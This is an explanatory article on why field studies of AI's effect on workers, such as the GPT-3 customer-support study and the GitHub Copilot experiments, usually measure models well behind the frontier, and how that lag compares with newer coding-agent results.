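# The Lag Between AI Field Studies and the Newest AI Models

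## Why studies of AI at work test older models

Economists and computer scientists run experiments to measure how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's work, such as whether a programmer finishes a job sooner with an AI tool or a support agent resolves more customer problems in an hour. The most trusted kind is the field experiment, in which researchers give the tool to some workers and not others, at random or in stages, while everyone does their usual work. Most recent experiments test tools that run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and release successive named versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

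A field experiment can take years to go from plan to journal, and AI companies release dozens of models in that time. By publication, the model that workers used in the study is usually no longer the frontier, the most capable AI model publicly available on a given date. Policymakers, managers and forecasters who rely on published evidence are therefore learning about an earlier model vintage, the generation of the tested model as identified by its release date. This delay can make AI progress look slower than it is.

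### The life of a field experiment

Research on people normally starts with approval from an ethics board, which is fairly quick. The University of Michigan (2024) reported that its behavioural research board took a median of 33 days for "expedited" review, the track for low-risk studies, in the fiscal year then under way, up from 18 days a year earlier. Studies that qualify as exempt took 10.5 days. Many teams also preregister by filing a public plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they cannot pick out a flattering result afterwards.

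The time needed to reach an agreement with a firm is hard to predict. The firm has to withhold a possibly useful tool from some of its staff, hand over data on their performance and let outsiders publish the result. Its lawyers and security staff will want to review the study. A company that already plans to introduce a tool team by team may agree quickly, while another may take many months or back out. The study's AI model is often fixed at this stage, because someone has to buy, build or approve a particular tool before any worker can use it. Researchers then recruit workers and collect data. Because workers differ a great deal, researchers need many people or many months of records to detect a modest effect.

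Researchers then analyse the data and usually release a working paper or preprint, a version made public before other experts have reviewed it. Even this release can be delayed. In the World Bank's *The long slog of publishing in economics*, Berk Özler, a lead economist at the bank, writes that economists present a draft at conferences and seminars before they send it to a journal, and that some who have two-year results wait for the five-year follow-up.

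Peer review is the longest stage for which good figures exist. In 2002, Glenn Ellison drew attention to the slowdown in economics publishing. Two decades later, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson found no improvement in *Publishing Economics* (2022). They studied 308 articles published in 2020 in four of the five most prestigious economics journals and in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The time from submission to acceptance averaged 26 months, with a median of 22, and one article in ten took 50 months or more. The average had been 25 months in 2012–13. In 2020, the average was 14 months at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and seven at *Nature* and *PNAS*. Accepted economics articles waited about eight more months to appear in an issue, though this matters less now that many journals post accepted articles online.

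Most of these articles go through several rounds of review. In a sample of 241 articles from three of the top journals, Hadavand and colleagues found that about half went back and forth three times and 22% four times. Authors have the manuscript for much of that time. 56% took more than six months to return the first revision, and a quarter took more than a year. Hadavand and colleagues attribute much of this delay to procrastination. Özler partly disagrees, citing a ten-page referee report he received that grew to more than 30 pages once he and his co-authors had answered it.

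These averages count only time at the journal that finally accepted the article, so they exclude time lost to rejections elsewhere. *American Economic Review: Insights*, which publishes short articles, was faster, accepting papers after four months on average. Hadavand and colleagues' own study of slow publishing was marked "forthcoming" in June 2022 and appeared in the first issue of its journal's 2024 volume.

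Working papers avoid most of this delay, and economists read them. But Hadavand and colleagues point out that journalists often ask whether a study has passed peer review, and that university administrators and the media give unreviewed papers less credit. A result therefore tends to come out twice, first as a working paper and then, two or three years later, in a journal with the same data.

### What happens to the frontier in the meantime

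The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful measure of frontier models' capabilities. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change roughly sixteen times during the 26 months that an economics article spends under review on average.

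A tested model's lag behind the frontier can be measured at three moments. The *lag at testing* is how far behind the model was when the researchers collected their data. The *lag at publication* is how far behind it was when the study first appeared, usually as a working paper. The *lag at reading* is how far behind it is when someone cites or relies on the study. Only the lag at reading keeps growing. By the time a study appears in a journal, its lag at reading may be several times its lag at publication, even though the article's date is recent.

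Suppose a team chooses a model on the day of its release, starts the experiment six months later, collects data for six months and spends another four writing the working paper. These durations are invented for illustration, and many studies take longer. The scores come from Epoch.

| Moment | Months after the model's release | ECI points behind, if the team chose GPT-4 (March 2023) | ECI points behind, if the team chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
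|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection starts | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Data collection ends | 12 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Working paper appears | 16 | 4 | about 20 |

The timetable is the same in both columns, but the lag at publication is five times larger in the second. The earlier study's lag stayed smaller because GPT-4 kept its lead for a long time. The later study was overtaken by the faster progress that began in September 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models without this feature. A study that follows the same schedule as one in 2023 therefore ends up much further behind the newest models.

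It is not always easy to tell which model a study tested. A firm's tool may switch to a newer model halfway through an experiment, so the estimate averages the effects of both models, and a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers many models.

### Months, ECI points and time horizon

The lag in months is the simplest to compute, but it counts every month equally, and the table shows why that can mislead. ECI points correct for this. A third unit is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

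METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take; where nobody has a usable time, an expert estimates one. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

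Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half for any β.

Someone who read a study of workers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, would be reading about a model released a little over eleven months earlier, on 24 February 2025. Anthropic alone had released six other models in between. Epoch AI's index gives the older model 141.8 and the newer one 155.0, a difference of 13.2 points, or about eleven months of progress at the recent pace. The top score that day was 156.2, for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, so the lag at reading was 14.4 points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the older model a time horizon of 60 minutes, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the newer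 one 11 hours 59 minutes, a twelvefold increase, or between three and four doublings.

These last two figures come from different editions of the scale. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had affected older models less. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party tracker, so an apparent decline between an early report and a later one may reflect only the change in method. Epoch's scores also shift between editions, though by less. One of its tables lists o1, an OpenAI model of December 2024, at 142.3, and a later one lists it at 142.7. Figures from different editions are therefore not strictly comparable, and small differences between them are not meaningful.

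The uncertainty within a single edition is larger still. Metavert gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. The two measures also rank the newer models differently. GPT-5.4, released a month after Claude Opus 4.6, scores higher on the ECI but has a time horizon of only about 5.7 hours. The increase in time horizon since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore either sixfold or twelvefold, depending on which newer model is used.

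Someone who reads an old study today may not be able to measure the lag in time horizon. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and it added no new models to its page between May and early October 2026. The reader can still measure the lag in months or ECI points.

### When the lag makes readers too pessimistic

The worry about the lag takes the form of a short argument. Published studies describe older models, newer models are better, and so AI does more for workers today than the published numbers suggest. Anyone who goes by those numbers will underrate it. The conclusion follows only under three conditions:

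1. The effect on workers grows as models improve.
2. Workplaces actually use the newer models.
3. Readers take the old number as current.

People most readily assume the condition that AI's effect on work grows as models improve, but the ECI and the time horizon cannot establish it because neither measures workers using AI. METR stresses that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, and that AI agents do much worse when people judge all of their work than when an automatic check decides. A better model might save a worker more time, or it might save the same amount because the old one already did that part of the job well enough. It could also help workers whom the older model slowed down. Evidence on this comes from experiments that give comparable people older or newer models, and from repeat studies of the same kind of worker about a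 year apart.

Even if the effect grows with newer models, a 2024 study still describes quite well a company that uses a 2024 tool, though it would understate what the company could gain by switching. Much of the disagreement over old evidence comes from confusing the question of what AI does in workplaces now with the question of what the newest models would do there. Surveys and records of the tools firms have adopted, such as those from Denmark, help answer the first question.

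How readers treat an old number depends a good deal on its wording. Carlo Iacono of Charles Sturt University contrasts the statement that GPT-4o reached a certain score in September 2024, which is a dated observation, with the statement that large language models reach that score, which is a claim about the present. The second statement also generalizes to a whole class of AI, although the researchers tested only one model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent studies of generative AI and found that only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. He picked the studies by hand and coded them alone, with help from an AI model, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Audits of thousands of papers give a firmer measure of the lag. Recent papers can also use old models, as in three preprints in his set that went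 online on 15 July 2026 with models he estimated to be between 455 and 722 days old.

Iacono also argues that conclusions go out of date at different speeds. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something may be outdated by a single release. Findings about trust, learning or how an office organises its work tend to last longer, although they still depend on the tool. The output gain measured in a field experiment falls somewhere between, since it reflects both the model and the people who use it. Old gains can also distort economists' forecasts when the date of the model is lost.

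The same delay can make people too optimistic. An experiment from 2023 may have compared workers who had an AI assistant with colleagues who had none. Today those colleagues may have their own chatbot, so the firm's tool would add less than the experiment found. Products can also lose abilities. Iacono notes that Anthropic may route requests that trip the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a study that used the newer model throughout would overstate what some users now get. Readers who know about the lag can overcorrect by multiplying an old estimate by the progress of the models. A twelvefold longer time horizon does not imply that workers gain twelve times as much, or even twice as much.

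## Customer-support agents with an assistant built on GPT-3

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the oldest of the well-known field studies of AI at work. It followed customer-support agents, who answer customers' questions by chat, as their company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Productivity rose by about 15%, a figure that economists still cite and that has been used in a ten-year economic forecast.

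### The company and its assistant

The company, which the study does not name, belongs to the Fortune 500 and sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. Most of its support agents worked in the Philippines, many of them for outsourcing contractors. They answered technical questions about topics such as payroll, taxes and account access, in chats that lasted about 40 minutes on average. They spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of support agents leave each year, so a company always has many beginners. This company considered agents to be "in training" for their first two months and "very experienced" after six.

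A separate AI company supplied the assistant. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the supplier trained GPT-3 further on past support chats labelled with outcomes such as how long each chat took and whether the agent had solved the problem, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. It then trained the system to favour replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and kept a professional tone.

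During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's internal documentation. Customers never saw these suggestions, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. Agents followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

The company ran a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020 and then extended the assistant in stages, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people could teach. The company also capped the number of users because the tool was expensive. As a result, colleagues on the same team got access at different times. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had the assistant in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

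This uneven timing made the comparison possible. The data cover three million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021, and 1,636 of those agents received the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how an agent's output changed after getting the tool with how output changed over the same months among agents without it. They estimated this equation:

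y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the output of agent i in month t, usually the number of customer problems solved per hour. The term δ_t controls for whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i controls for lasting differences between agents. X_it accounts for how long the agent had been in the job, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. AI_it equals one once the agent has the assistant and zero before, so β is the assistant's estimated effect.

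With these controls, the estimated gain from the assistant is 0.30 problems an hour, far less than the raw gap of 0.8. Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it solved 1.7, but the agents who got it were already solving 2.0 before it arrived.

Managers chose who went to the training sessions, so they could have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date on which the first member of an agent's team got access, which should depend less on that agent's own prospects. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. The pilot also suggested a gain, although the researchers had no records of its control group and had to compare the treated workers with all other agents. The main result is still limited to a subset of the agents because the contractors did not record solved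 problems consistently.

### Large gains for beginners, almost none for veterans

The gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15.2%, appeared in the first month and lasted until the data ended. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled more chats at the same time. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed, so on average the extra speed did not lower quality.

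The lowest-rated fifth of agents by skill solved 36% more problems an hour with the assistant, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best and most experienced agents had small declines in the share of problems they solved and in customer satisfaction.

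Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% among 5,179 agents in their working paper and 15% among 5,172 agents in the journal article (2025). Both percentages describe the same gain of 0.30 problems an hour. The researchers first divided it by an average of 2.12 and later by 1.97, the average before agents had the tool. The reported gain for less skilled and less experienced workers fell from 34% in the working paper to 30% in the authors' manuscript of November 2024.

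That manuscript also estimates that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. The working paper's exact gain of 13.8% implies a 12% reduction, but the newer gain of 15.2% implies 13%.

### From the newest model to one five years old

| Event | Date | Frontier model at the time | Months GPT-3 was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot starts | August 2020 | GPT-3 (June 2020) | 0 |
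| Last chats in the data | June 2021 | GPT-3 | 0 |
| First working paper | April 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 33 |
| Journal issue | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 58 |

There was no lag at the time of testing. The pilot began two months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. By the time the working paper went online on 24 April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for five months and GPT-4 for almost six weeks. The costs given in the 2024 manuscript roughly indicate the gap between the two models. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, while an outside estimate puts the computing cost of GPT-4 at $65 million. Anyone who cites the study in October 2026 is relying on results from a model more than six years old.

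Peer review explains only about half of the delay. The journal issue appeared 47 months after the last chat in the study, and the first working paper took 22 of those months to come out. Reading working papers instead of journals would therefore have helped less than usual.

Early readers also had trouble seeing the lag. In the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the model "a recent version of GPT" and discussed both GPT-3 and GPT-4 in their technical background, so someone reading it in late 2023 could easily have assumed that the agents used something close to the latest ChatGPT. The later manuscript identifies the model as GPT-3.

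Despite the long lag, the study found that GPT-3 gave beginners a large and immediate gain, so a study of an old model can still produce encouraging results. Someone who relied on this paper in 2023 may have underrated the newest models, but would not have concluded that AI fails to help workers.

### The size of the gain and the reason for it

The 15% gain comes from comparing agents at one company who used a GPT-3 assistant with agents there who had no such tool. During normal operation, the assistant gave no suggestions in 30% to 40% of the chats of agents who had it, and a newer model could probably give useful ones in many of those chats. Cost also limited the assistant's use, but is less likely to stop a company today. However, some of the gain came from the company's own chats and documents, and a newer model would still need such material to suggest how the best agents at a particular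 company handle a payroll question. The 15% could therefore be too low for a current assistant with good company data, or too high for a general chatbot without it.

The explanation for the gain may last longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others. This would explain why beginners gained most, since the best agents were receiving a version of their own advice. The researchers also compared the wording of chats by high- and low-skilled agents on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). Among agents with the assistant, the similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, a fair amount given that an agent's own chats before and after getting the tool scored only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and customers' questions may also have changed over the period.

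When software failures took the assistant down, agents who had used it for some time still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was clear among those who had followed its suggestions closely and absent among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that agents learned something they could use without the tool. If so, what they learned would stay useful however old the model became.

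The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the assistant had seen few examples of the rarest. The benefit depended on how much more the assistant knew than the agent using it. A more capable model should know more than an experienced agent on more topics, so the finding that veterans gain nothing is the most likely to go out of date.

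The mechanism could also weaken over time. The assistant learned from top agents, who increasingly followed its suggestions even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions may have less original material to learn from. They saw no sign of this during the study. Agents who got the assistant later, with more recent updates, gained about as much in their first month as those who got it early.

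### Newer assistants at Alibaba

Two later experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, show how much of this carries over to newer models. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. In January and February 2024, the company gave a random half of them an assistant that used Qwen, Alibaba's own family of language models. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

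The newer model produced a smaller gain in speed at Alibaba. Agents with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall, compared with 8.5% at the software company. Customers gave slightly higher ratings and came back with the same problem just as often as before. The setting probably explains more of the difference than the model does. Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes, the assistant helped only with the opening, and agents used it in about a fifth of their chats. Company rules also determined which solutions agents could offer.

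The pattern across agents was similar, but more pronounced among the top agents. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their earlier customer ratings and found that the lowest fifth gained most, with chats 5.9% shorter and ratings 0.81 points higher on a five-point scale. Ratings for the top fifth fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers had to contact support again. When these agents used the tool, they switched between simultaneous chats more and left customers waiting longer.

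These rating changes look large next to an average gain of 0.04 points. Agents picked out for an unusually good or bad month tend to drift back towards their normal level anyway. Comparing top agents who had the tool with top agents who did not should remove this drift, because it would affect both groups alike, but the figures for each fifth still warrant more caution than the overall average. Ni and colleagues also cite a separate customer-support study by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) that likewise found larger gains for less experienced or less skilled workers. The advantage for beginners has therefore appeared with more than one tool, but the experiment provides no evidence that a newer model had begun to help the best agents.

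The second experiment, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), involved 647 Alibaba support workers in August 2024. For a small set of standard problems, about 6% of chats, an AI system answered customers itself while a worker supervised and could take over. These chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. The system completed 35% of its chats without human help. Those chats took about a third of the time a person needed, and the customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they gave much lower ratings than customers served by a person.

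Across all chats, the time saved was 3.2%, with no significant change in quality. These results may understate AI's total effect by then, because Alibaba had offered its earlier assistant to all agents that February and the control group may have been using it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the chats workers still handled themselves became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers had more attention to give them. That benefit came from taking work away, whereas the GPT-3 assistant helped by showing beginners what good agents do. The older explanation should hold where people still write the replies and read an assistant's suggestions. Where the AI talks to customers directly, beginners get less of the practice from which agents in the original study seem to have learned.

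## Programmers with code completion, and later with coding agents

The GPT-3 assistant in customer support suggested replies that a person could use or ignore. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI tool for programmers, similarly suggested the next few lines of code while the programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed field experiments with Copilot at three companies and estimated that developers who used it completed 26% more tasks. Many developers have since moved to coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming work by themselves. Two studies from 2026 measured output with these newer tools.

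### Three company experiments with an early Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, built Copilot with OpenAI and opened it to the public in June 2022. Three companies then tested it to decide how widely to adopt it. According to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, the companies designed and ran the experiments. The researchers analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft.

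| Company | Developers | Experiment | Who got Copilot first | Gain in pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | A random half | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture, offices in Southeast Asia | 320 | July to December 2023 | A random 61% | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Everyone, in random order over six weeks | 54.0% (42.6) |

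A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before they become part of the software. Cui and colleagues treated each pull request as a completed task.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the experiment early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. As a result, there was a large difference in Copilot use between the two groups for only a short time.

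Comparing invited with uninvited developers would mix users with people who never tried the tool, so the researchers used the random invitation as an "instrument". In its simplest form, this method divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share who used the tool. If 40% of one group and none of the other used it, and output differed by 10%, the effect on users would be 25%. The analysis also gave more weight to weeks when use differed most between the groups, so the Microsoft figure depends heavily on the period around March 2023.

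To combine the companies, the researchers weighted each estimate by its precision:

β = Σ(β_e / σ_e²) / Σ(1 / σ_e²)

Here β_e is the estimate from experiment e, and σ_e is its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, although the manufacturer employed more than half of the developers. The result is a gain of 26.08% with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The combined analysis covers 4,867 people, partly because Cui and colleagues removed Microsoft participants who were not software developers.

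The estimated gains differed for other measures. Commits, which are saved sets of related code changes, rose by 13.6% (standard error 10.0), and attempts to compile the code rose by 38.4% (12.6). Accenture had also started an earlier trial but abandoned it when layoffs affected 42% of participants. Including that trial, with assumptions about who used Copilot, lowers the estimated gain in pull requests to 21.3%.

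Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. At Microsoft, 82% of developers with shorter tenure eventually tried it, compared with 72% of those with longer tenure. This matches the pattern among support agents, but the evidence comes from subgroups at a single company, where even the overall estimate was imprecise.

### From suggested lines to whole tasks

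| Event | Date | Newest widely used kind of coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft experiment | September 2022 to April 2023 | Code completion |
| Experiments at the other two companies | July to December 2023 | Chat inside the code editor, from September 2023 |
| First public version of the study | September 2024 | Chat inside the code editor |
| Revised draft | June 2025 | Coding agents |
| *Management Science* | 2026 | Coding agents with newer models |

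The first public version appeared 17 months after the Microsoft experiment ended. The blog post *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar* cites it with the date 5 September 2024. Sida Peng, a co-author, entered the study in a public registry a month later, so it was not preregistered. The pooled estimate is the same in Cui and colleagues' February 2025 draft and the *Management Science* version, so journal readers in 2026 got a figure that had been public for at least a year and was based on a tool from 2022–23.

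Copilot was the newest product of its kind when Microsoft tested it, but its model soon fell behind. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), GitHub made no significant update to that model until November 2023, when it moved to GPT-4, which had been available since March. The manufacturer's whole rollout and most of Accenture's experiment therefore used an older model.

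The change from code completion to coding agents matters at least as much. With code completion, a developer decides what to build and where the change belongs, then accepts or rejects each suggestion. A better model offers better suggestions, but the developer still works through the code piece by piece. From early 2025, developers could describe a task to a coding agent and watch it search the project, edit several files, run tests and correct its own mistakes. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that works unattended. A developer assigns it a reported problem, and it works on a remote machine and returns a pull request.

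A lag in months or ECI points measures how much models have improved. It leaves out this change in who does which part of the work, so adjusting the 26% for model progress alone can't give an estimate for coding agents.

### What newer tools did to output on GitHub

Demirer and Musolff, who had both worked on the Copilot experiments, and Yang compared the kinds of tool using a single method. They used the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. Some tools also leave public traces. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a configuration file with a fixed name, so a developer probably started using it around the date they first edited a file with that name.

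The researchers paired each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active one who did not, and used the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because by 2025 many developers used AI without leaving a public trace, so a same-year comparison would have put some of them in the group supposedly without AI. They measured each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's own earlier average.

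The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after the start. A release is a version of the software packaged for others to use.

| Outcome | Code completion, taken up in 2022 | Supervised coding agents, taken up in 2025 | Work by unattended coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
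| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

MIT Sloan summarised the study in September 2026 as a gain in coding activity of up to 180%. That number is the sum of the three figures for commits, which come from different groups of people. The 2022 group was already much more active than the others, so the researchers did not observe a 180% rise in anyone's output as that person moved between tools.

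The percentages are also averages across developers, and total output can grow far less. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from one commit a week to two and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but the pair's combined output rises by only 11%. This matters in their data because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from supervised agents and the most active quarter 62%. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised code contributions by 3.6%.

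Because developers chose when to start using a tool, they may have started just as a busy period began. Demirer and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a burst of activity that faded. People who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a lasting gain of 23%. Docker itself may help developers, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on the distortion from this timing. Subtracting it would still leave most of the 109% rise in commits measured for supervised agents.

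The randomised experiments offer another check, but a weak one, because their estimates are so imprecise that they are compatible with a wide range of results. Demirer and colleagues consider their estimate for code completion consistent with that of Cui and colleagues, although they find a 36% gain in commits, compared with 13.6% in the experiments, and an 11% gain in pull requests, compared with 26%.

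### Why more code led to fewer extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with new effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to ship. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

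G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily extra output from that stage can replace effort at the next one. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the results for code completion, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Such a low σ means code and review are poor substitutes. With these values, the model predicts that a 228% increase in lines of code leads to 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests and 9% more releases. These figures are fairly close to the measured gains.

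With these values, even a tool that produced unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if it didn't help with the later stages. On this account, a better AI model behind a completion tool could have done little to increase the output of finished software, and coding agents produce a larger gain because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. But the researchers' model is highly simplified, with two parameters fitted to five numbers, and they treat the values as suggestive.

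The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they took up the tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimated gains were about 1% for users of GitHub's supervised agent and zero for users of OpenAI's Codex. The figures also don't account for the size of a release, so one with twice as many new features still counts as one.

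The number of new apps for Apple devices rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. But total ratings or downloads in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

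Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether this means that many of the additional apps are poor or that people have no more time and attention for new apps than before. They also had barely a year of data since coding agents became common, and their store data do not cover the software companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses.

### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed the review stage directly at a mid-sized business software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (those accepted into the company's code) within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude Code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April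 2026.

Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company in those months also affected this increase. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as the customer-support study did, comparing developers whose AI use changed with those whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as use increased.

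The estimate assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have followed the same path. Output before the start date gave no reason to doubt this, but people who never touched the tools at a company that pressed everyone to use them are an unusual comparison group. The researchers also tried two statistical methods designed for tools that people take up at different times. Averaged over the months after adoption, these gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 42% from the basic method. The researchers argue that the two alternatives wrongly attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to general changes over time instead of the tools. They are confident that the tools raised output but much less confident about the size of the gain.

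Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of colleagues reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not undo changes more often than before. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues had no data on product defects or the value of the added code, and they regard the company as close to a best case.

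The gains were also concentrated in newer code. Pull requests rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues see this as consistent with the trial in which experienced open-source developers were slower with AI on mature projects.

### Better models or more practice

The two studies of newer tools reach different conclusions about why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of code completion, whose model stayed the same through 2022. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice.

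He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but they could not separate this effect from that of new models. When they tested a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. On a steep upward trend, almost any date can look like a turning point. The rise after Opus 4.5 may reflect the new model, but it is a single rise near the end of the period studied.

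If better models caused the growth, the 26% estimate is too low partly because the model was old. If practice with the tools caused it, the estimate is too low partly because the experiments were short, and a two-month trial of the newest model would have the same problem.

### How far the old estimate is off

Demirer and colleagues offer the fairest comparison between old and new tools because they measured both by the same method. Supervised coding agents raised pull requests by 65%, compared with 11% for code completion. Agents raised releases by 20% and code completion by 10%, a difference only about twice its standard error. Use of new apps showed no gain.

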